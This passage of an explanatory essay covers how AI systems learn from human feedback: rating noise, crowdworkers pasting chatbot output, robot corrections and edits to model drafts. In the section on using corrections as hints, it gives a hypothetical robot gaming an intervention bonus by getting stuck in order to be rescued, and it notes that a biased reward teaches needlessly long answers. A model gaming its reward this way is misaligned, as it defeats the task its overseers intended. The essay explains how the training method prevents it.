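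Judges can also fail to pay attention. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), researchers asked 41 crowdworkers whether "they" in a sentence meant one person or several. They had to throw out the work of 23, which raised the cost from $41 to $93 per 100 usable judgments. One contractor who rated answers for AI companies told Cox that they chose at random or deliberately picked the worst one.

Random choices do limited harm if enough raters are honest. Suppose a fifth of raters click at random and the rest pick the better answer 80 percent of the time. The better answer is still chosen in 74 percent of comparisons. The reward model will underestimate the difference between the answers but put them in the right order.

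When raters outsource their choices to a chatbot, the errors are harder to average away because they can all lean in the same direction. Suppose two answers are equally good, and a fifth of raters consult a chatbot that always favors the longer one. The longer answer then wins 60 percent of the time. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, a reward model will score it about 0.4 points higher, the natural logarithm of 60/40, and a model trained on this reward will learn to write needlessly long answers.

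Judgments are easier to check than written demonstrations, because an employer can cheaply ask five people the same question or include questions with known answers. These checks catch careless raters, but they don't reliably catch chatbots, which can pass many such tests. In Xu and Malkin's survey, however, 67 percent of suspected AI users answered a reading question correctly, compared with 91 percent of everyone else. The suspected users may have used AI for the writing and clicked through the rest.

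### Remedies and their limits

Hiring better writers solves the problem of knowledge but not necessarily motivation, as the dismissals at Mercor show. Employers can supervise a small group more closely. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* found that locally recruited people were more accurate than crowdworkers who described themselves as language experts. Small groups produce less, though. In *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025), annotators inside the organization wrote about 1,500 conversations, while a larger outside group wrote about 5,000.

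**Higher pay**, which some of the researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues recommend, may not stop workers from pasting. If the price of a summary doubles, honest workers and those who paste both earn twice as much per hour, so pasting still pays four times as much. Paying for quality helps only if reviewers can tell good work from polished work. Well-paid workers have more to lose if they are caught, but that matters only if reviewers can detect cheating. Sehgal and colleagues found more AI use on better-paid jobs, even after accounting for how long the jobs took. Those jobs may have been harder or involved more writing, so this doesn't show that higher pay causes cheating. None of these studies varied the pay.

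Monitoring workers can backfire. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they still suspected at least 27.5 percent of workers of using AI, and 29 percent gave useless answers such as "yes" or "traffic jam" to questions that needed a sentence. Some workers seem to have switched off the software that recorded their typing. In Veselovsky and colleagues' follow-up, workers told directly not to use AI kept fewer of the essential keywords, even among the summaries that looked human. Perhaps the request led some of the weaker writers to do the work themselves, which would lower the quality but give a more honest record.

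Detectors also wrongly flag answers that people wrote themselves. Suppose one catches 90 percent of AI answers and wrongly flags 5 percent of human ones. If a third of the answers come from AI, about 90 percent of its flags are correct. If only 1 percent come from AI, about 15 percent of its flags are correct. An internal document for companies that check OpenAI's contractors tells reviewers not to use detection software, because it is unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern of a person's work instead. That approach makes sense when a few people do most of the cheating. Without the most frequent 5 percent, the share of AI-assisted submissions in Sehgal and colleagues' data would fall from 1 percent to 0.4 percent.

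Employers can **ask people to choose or edit text instead of writing it**, accepting that a language model will produce the text and paying people for their judgment of it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes WANLI, a dataset for which a model proposed difficult examples and people filtered and relabeled them. In the study of inside and outside annotators, people wrote the user's side of a conversation and corrected the model's replies. This takes less work than writing from nothing, so people have less reason to hand it to a chatbot. But the laziest option is now to approve the draft unchanged, and the employer can't tell whether an unchanged draft was already good or nobody read it.

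## Are corrections and edits easier to give well than full demonstrations?

A *correction* changes part of what a machine is doing. If a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee starts to tilt it, a person can take over for a few seconds, level the cup and let go. An *edit* is a correction to a text. Corrections take less work than full demonstrations because the person only has to fix the part that is going wrong, and can leave alone whatever the machine already does better than they could.

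Corrections also come from the situations where the machine needs help. A machine that copies demonstrations can drift into situations that the demonstrator never faced, as the Atari machines probably did. Good demonstrations rarely show how to recover from these situations. According to *π*0.6* (2025), in which the robotics company Physical Intelligence describes its training method, someone who takes over at that point can show the robot how to recover.

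In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) recorded 20,000 steps of a person driving a simulated car through heavy traffic. The person reached the destination 95 percent of the time, but a machine trained to copy the recording never did, and on average covered only 16 percent of the route. Since the person drove well, the quality of the demonstrations doesn't explain the failure. A machine that drove itself while a person took over when necessary succeeded 76 percent of the time, after only 2,900 steps of human driving.

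But corrections are useful only if the learner interprets them well. Four older methods that also learned from a person's takeovers used 4,900 to 6,900 steps of human driving and succeeded 1 to 46 percent of the time.

### Three ways to interpret a push

Suppose a robot is about to carry coffee over a laptop, and someone pushes its arm 10 centimeters to the side. The robot could treat the push as a short demonstration and move its arm 10 centimeters from the old path next time. This assumes that 10 centimeters was the best distance.

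The learner could also treat the push as a choice among all the pushes the person might have made. To do this, it has to translate each push into a full trajectory. Jeon and colleagues describe the usual formula:

ψ(Δq) = ξ_R + A⁻¹Δq

Here ξ_R is the robot's planned path, Δq is the push, and A⁻¹ spreads the push smoothly along the path while keeping the start and end fixed. The learner then applies the Boltzmann-rational model to the bent paths. This interpretation assumes that the person considered stronger and weaker pushes and rejected them.

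The third interpretation is that the corrected path is better than the original one, so the correction is an ordinary comparison between two runs. This interpretation assumes the least, because it allows that the person may have known of much better paths but been unable to produce them or unwilling to push that hard.

Suppose the person can push the arm 0, 10, 20 or 30 centimeters away from the laptop, and the learner starts with even odds on two explanations. In the first, every 10 centimeters of distance earns a point. In the second, 10 centimeters is ideal, and every 10 centimeters of deviation loses a point. β is 1, and the person pushes the arm 10 centimeters.

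| How the learner interprets the push | Probability of this push if farther is better | Probability if 10 cm is ideal | Resulting belief in "farther is better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice among four pushes | 9% | 53% | 14% |
| Same, but each 10 cm of pushing costs one point of effort | 25% | 46% | 35% |
| Better than the original path | 73% | 73% | 50% |

If the person wanted more clearance but the arm was stiff, the first interpretation makes the learner somewhat confident in the wrong answer. The comparison leaves the question open, and a later push from the new path could settle it. This more cautious approach requires more corrections.

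### Learning from improvements that are not the best

A theory called *coactive learning* shows that a learner can get by on small improvements. Thorsten Joachims and Pannaga Shivaswamy introduced it in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (2012). The learner represents each option by a list of features, φ, and assumes that its value to the user is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights w*. In each round:

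1. The learner shows the option that is best under its current weights.
2. The user returns an option that is at least somewhat better.
3. The learner adds the features of the user's option to its weights and subtracts the features of its own.

The user never has to provide the best option or state how much better their option is than the learner's. In the theory, α measures the improvement as a fraction, namely how much of the gap between the learner's option and the best option the user closes. If the learner's path is worth 60 points, the best path 100 and the corrected path 64, α is 0.1.

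If every correction closes at least a share α of the gap, the learner's average shortfall after T rounds is at most

2R‖w*‖ / (α√T)

where R is the largest possible length of a feature list and ‖w*‖ is the length of the true weights. The proof takes three steps. The learner's weights are the sum of all the changes that users made, so multiplying them by the true weights gives the total improvement, which is at least α times the total shortfall. The weights also grow slowly, to a length of at most 2R√T, because the learner always shows its current favorite and each change therefore points away from what it already believes. The total improvement can't exceed the product of the two lengths, and dividing by αT gives the limit.

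Small improvements make learning slower but don't change where it ends up. If each correction closes a tenth of the gap instead of half, the guarantee is five times weaker, and it takes 25 times as many rounds to make up the difference.

The theory also covers corrections that fall short of the assumed improvement or make things worse. The average shortfall, divided by α, is added to the limit. If the average shortfall is one point and α is 0.1, the limit rises by ten points, and more rounds don't remove this increase. Coactive learning therefore works much better with corrections that make only small improvements than with corrections that are persistently wrong.

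### How good are real corrections?

Many learning methods assume that people's corrections are close to optimal. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Q-OIL* with eight people experienced in steering robots. Each person supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks (24 training runs in total) and took over with a 3D joystick when they thought it necessary.

To judge the corrections, the researchers trained a strong policy for each task and used it to estimate how many steps remained after any action. An action's score is the number of steps left after it divided by the number left after the best possible action, so a perfect action scores 1. Full demonstrations averaged 1.91 and corrections averaged 3.16, so by this measure the corrections were worse.

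The people who took over often made little progress. In 83 percent of the stretches they controlled, the robot advanced more slowly than the strong policy would have, and in 30 percent it ended up farther from the goal than when they started. Only 52 to 70 percent of the people's actions were better than the ones the robot would have taken. That weakens even the cautious interpretation, in which a correction is just an improvement. However, a single action may look worse than the whole correction, as when a person backs the arm away from an object before making a better attempt.

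The score probably exaggerates the difference between corrections and demonstrations. An action that wastes five steps scores 1.1 if 50 steps remain and 2 if five remain, and people who take over partway through a task tend to be closer to the end. The estimates may also be less reliable in the positions where robots get stuck. But there are good reasons to expect corrections to be worse. Someone who takes over has to work out what went wrong while the arm is already in an awkward place, whereas a demonstrator starts from a position they know and can plan ahead.

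People's corrections also differed from what the robot eventually learned to do, even though both succeeded about 70 to 80 percent of the time. A person might grasp an object from the left while the robot was learning to grasp it from the right. Copying the correction could then keep the robot from settling on either method, though both work.

### When people step in

Teegavarapu and colleagues also found that people usually took over after the robot's recent progress had stalled or reversed, rather than at its first bad action. The robot's latest action was about equally good whether or not someone took over at that moment. This may partly be because the study's protocol had participants step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress.

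A rule based on stalled progress predicted 61 percent of takeovers in new data, compared with 45 percent for a rule based on bad actions. But only about 18 percent of its predictions were correct. Most of what makes a person step in at a particular moment remains unexplained.

People's corrections depend partly on their expectations. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a robot arm that put shapes into holes of matching colors. Without help, the robot would have succeeded in 75 percent of its 64 attempts for half of the people and in 25 percent for the other half.

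People corrected the competent robot earlier than the incompetent one, as long as its motion was direct or made its goal clear. Wang and colleagues had expected people to trust the competent robot and correct it late. People also corrected 10 percent of the competent robot's attempts that would have succeeded anyway, compared with 2 percent of the incompetent robot's. They missed 3 percent of the competent robot's failures and 11 percent of the incompetent robot's. The researchers suggest that people expect more of a good robot and give a bad one the benefit of the doubt.

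A learner that treats the absence of a correction as approval will therefore make more mistakes with a bad robot. The incompetent robot was heading for failure in 48 of its 64 attempts. If people missed 11 percent of those, about five of the roughly 21 attempts they left alone were failures, or 26 percent. The same calculation gives about 1 percent for the competent robot. (Wang and colleagues report 4 and 7 percent for these shares, which don't fit their other figures.)

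The study also tested the common assumption that people trade precision against effort when they correct a robot. More forceful corrections tended to be more precise, but the correlation was weak, so a learner shouldn't infer much from how hard someone pushed.

The timing of a correction can still help a learner work out what the person wants. If a robot moves toward a red hole and someone stops it halfway, the red hole is probably not the goal. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) tested this with 3,585 corrections from 120 people. At the start of a correction, a model given the timing, the place where the person grabbed the arm and the direction they first moved it inferred the goal better than models that lacked either the timing or the position. This held for corrections in the first 90 percent of the robot's motion. Once the person had let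 go, the timing added nothing, because people usually released the arm almost exactly at the goal.

### Turning corrections into preferences

The moments before a correction can also supply comparisons. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) builds two kinds of pairs from 876 corrections by the same 120 people. In the first, the corrected motion ranks above what the robot had planned to do next. In the second, each moment leading up to the takeover ranks below the previous one, as if the person were losing patience. Neither kind assumes that the correction was optimal.

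The first kind was especially good for inferring the goal, and the second for predicting when the person would step in. A learner that used both did well on both tests, including with people it had never seen. The researchers also tried assuming that the robot's behavior improved to a peak and then got worse, but this assumption fitted less well. They did not use any of these models to train a robot, so they did not test whether better inferences lead to better behavior.

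Cai and colleagues did train machines, but on a different kind of pair. Their system predicts the car's path over the next ten steps, about one second, and draws it on the screen. If the path leads to a crash, the person takes over before it happens. The system assumes that the person's action would also have been better than the machine's at the next few positions on the predicted path. One swerve away from a parked car teaches the machine about several dangerous positions that the car never reached.

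The assumption is less accurate at greater distances, since the right amount of steering depends on how close the car is. In tests with a simulated supervisor, the learner performed best when it extended each correction over four steps, and worse when it went beyond that. Cai and colleagues assume that the person always knows and performs the best correction, and they tested the method only in simulation.

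Showing people the robot's plan also lets them step in before a mistake begins, whereas even a skilled supervisor who waits for a visible mistake can only react afterward. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) describes a similar method on real robots. An operator inspects the upcoming motion and intervenes early, and the learner pairs the correction with the plan that the operator rejected. Robots trained this way made substantially fewer unnecessary recovery movements than robots trained on corrections that came after the mistake. Presumably, a robot trained mostly on late corrections can learn to make the mistakes as well as recover from them.

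### Using corrections as hints

Teegavarapu and colleagues' own method treats corrections as suggestions about where to explore. The robot trains by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for completing the task and a small bonus for each step when a person was in control. The bonus makes the robot more likely to try what the person did, while the task reward determines whether it learns to keep doing it. As the robot improves, people step in less often and the bonus fades.

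A simple bonus would teach the robot to get stuck in order to be rescued, because reinforcement learning passes the value of a reward back to the actions that led to it. Suppose the bonus is 0.1 per step, a correction lasts 20 steps, and each step counts 1 percent less than the one before. The bonuses then add up to about 1.8, which is more than the reward for finishing the task.

The method avoids this by keeping two estimates of how good each action is:

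1. The *task estimate* uses only the task reward.
2. The *optimistic estimate* adds the bonus for the current step, but takes the value of everything afterwards from the task estimate.
3. The robot learns to choose actions that the optimistic estimate rates highly, with a weak pull toward copying the corrections.

The bonus therefore applies only to the steps that people controlled, not to the mistakes before them. When the researchers merged the two estimates, performance fell as they raised the bonus. With separate estimates, performance stayed stable while the bonus varied by a factor of 50.

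When four real people supervised simulated robots, the method learned better than five alternatives, including one that only copied corrections. On a real robot arm, it succeeded 10 to 50 percent more often than the alternatives across three tasks and needed almost 30 percent less human effort. The researchers also used it to improve a large pretrained model that controls two arms. After training, the robot put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket in 50 percent of 30 attempts and poured coffee beans from a test tube in 70 percent of 10 attempts. The strongest alternative succeeded 0 percent of the time on the bottle task and 30 percent on the coffee bean task.

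The evidence from real robots is thin, since one person supervised all the training on the three single-arm tasks. The researchers found that the way a supervisor is simulated can change which learning method looks best. Copying corrections did well when the simulated supervisor stepped in at every bad action, and less well when it stepped in after progress stalled, as the real participants did. Earlier comparisons that simulated a supervisor stepping in at every bad action may therefore have favored the wrong methods.

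### Can robots pass the people who correct them?

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, trained robots to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes with a mixture of demonstrations, corrections and practice. After the robot had learned from demonstrations, the researchers repeated three steps:

1. The robot attempted the task, and an expert sometimes took over to fix mistakes. People recorded whether each attempt succeeded.
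2. A second model learned to predict, at each moment, how many steps remained until success.
3. The robot's model trained on all the data, with a label on each action that showed whether it had improved the prediction enough. At test time, the researchers asked it for actions with the positive label.

They labeled every human correction as positive, which they admit is reasonable only if experts always correct well. They also write that taking over is disruptive, that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality, and that corrections can't improve subtle qualities such as speed. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and leave refinement to practice. *ROVE*, the humanoid robot study in which copying interventions made a robot hesitant, doesn't assume that every correction is good and uses a learned estimate of progress to decide which interventions helped.

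The training more than doubled the robot's successful tasks per hour on laundry and espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate on the hardest tasks. These figures compare the robot with its earlier versions, so they don't show that it outperformed its operators. Physical Intelligence says practice might eventually lead to superhuman performance.

A later system did become faster than its operators at one narrow task. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) describes a small model that adjusts the motions of a large one and learns from each attempt. Collecting 15 minutes of practice data on plugging in an Ethernet cable took two hours. The robot then needed a median of 66 time steps for the task, compared with 146 in the operators' demonstrations and 228 before practice. Half of its attempts were faster than any demonstration. The operators were steering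 the robot remotely, so the result doesn't mean that it was faster than a person using their own hands.

Corrections were optional in that system, and trial and error probably deserves most of the credit for the speed.

*BEE* (2026) combines the two more selectively, based on the observation that people's corrections are reliable in some respects and variable in others. For instance, someone guiding a plug might always approach at the same angle but at varying speeds. The method keeps the robot close to the human where corrections agree and lets it experiment where they differ. It succeeded in 91 percent of attempts on average over three real tasks and one simulated task, compared with 58 percent for Physical Intelligence's method with the same amount of data. It would not catch a mistake that everyone makes in the same way, because the mistake would look reliable.

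### What edits to a text reveal

Millions of people now correct drafts written by language models, and a model can learn from these corrections in several ways. It can imitate the edited text, treat that text as better than the draft, or use the amount of editing as a measure of how bad the draft was.

If someone changes ten words of a 200-word draft, 95 percent of the "human" answer is still the machine's writing. The amount of editing is also a crude measure of how much an edit matters, because changing "can" to "cannot" alters one word and reverses the meaning, while moving a paragraph changes many words and may hardly matter.

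*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to learn from edits without retraining the model. A language model compares each draft with the user's edited version and writes a short description of what the user seems to want, such as brief sentences in a casual tone. For a new task, the system merges the descriptions from the most similar earlier tasks and adds the result to its instructions. The user can read and fix the descriptions. On summaries and emails, the method's drafts needed less editing than those from the alternatives the researchers tested. But the user was another language model, which had a stated preference and doesn't get tired of editing, so the experiment shows little about how real people edit.

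An unedited passage shows only that nobody thought a change was worth the effort. Suppose fixing a sentence would make it one point better but take two points of effort. If β is 1, the user will leave the sentence alone 73 percent of the time. As with tiring demonstrations, a learner that ignores the effort will rank the original above the better version.

Effort also affects which flaws people fix. Correcting a typo takes a second, while repairing a weak argument may mean rewriting the page. A learner will therefore get plenty of evidence about spelling and tone, but much less about whether the text makes sense.

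The user may also have missed the flaw. If people read 60 percent of a long draft carefully and fix 90 percent of the errors in that part, 46 percent of the errors remain. As with the robot that people left alone, how much a lack of edits proves depends on how good the drafts usually are. A learner could get better evidence by recording whether the user opened and scrolled through the text, or by asking about a few unedited passages.

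### Anchoring on the draft

Even a careful editor may write something different from what they would have written alone, because the draft influences what they think of. Some of the best evidence comes from professional translators, who have corrected machine translations for many years. Green, Heer and Manning (2013), in *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation*, found that translators worked faster and produced better translations when they edited machine output than when they started from scratch. Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, found that edited machine translations were simpler than translations written from scratch and stayed closer to the source language. So a draft can improve the average result while still making people write more like the machine.

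How much this matters for a learner depends on the kind of pull. Suppose a user's ideal text is at 10 on some scale, the draft is at 0, and the user's edit closes 60 percent of the gap. The edited text is at 6, so a learner that treats it as the ideal is wrong by 4 points. If each new draft starts from the last edited text and the user again closes 60 percent of the gap, the next two edits reach 8.4 and about 9.4. This is coactive learning with α = 0.6, and the drafts keep getting closer to what the user wants.

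The process stops early if the user accepts anything within 2 points of the ideal. The user then returns the draft at 8.4 unedited, and the learner gets no signal to change it. Asking the user to choose between that draft and a slightly different one could still reveal the remaining gap, since choosing takes almost no work.

More rounds of editing don't help if the draft changes what the editor considers ideal. Someone who would have argued against a proposal may read a fluent argument in favor, polish it and come to agree with it. Their edits would look the same as those of someone who agreed from the start. A developer could detect this by randomly giving similar users different drafts of the same text. If the edited versions differ greatly in substance, the drafts are influencing the answers.
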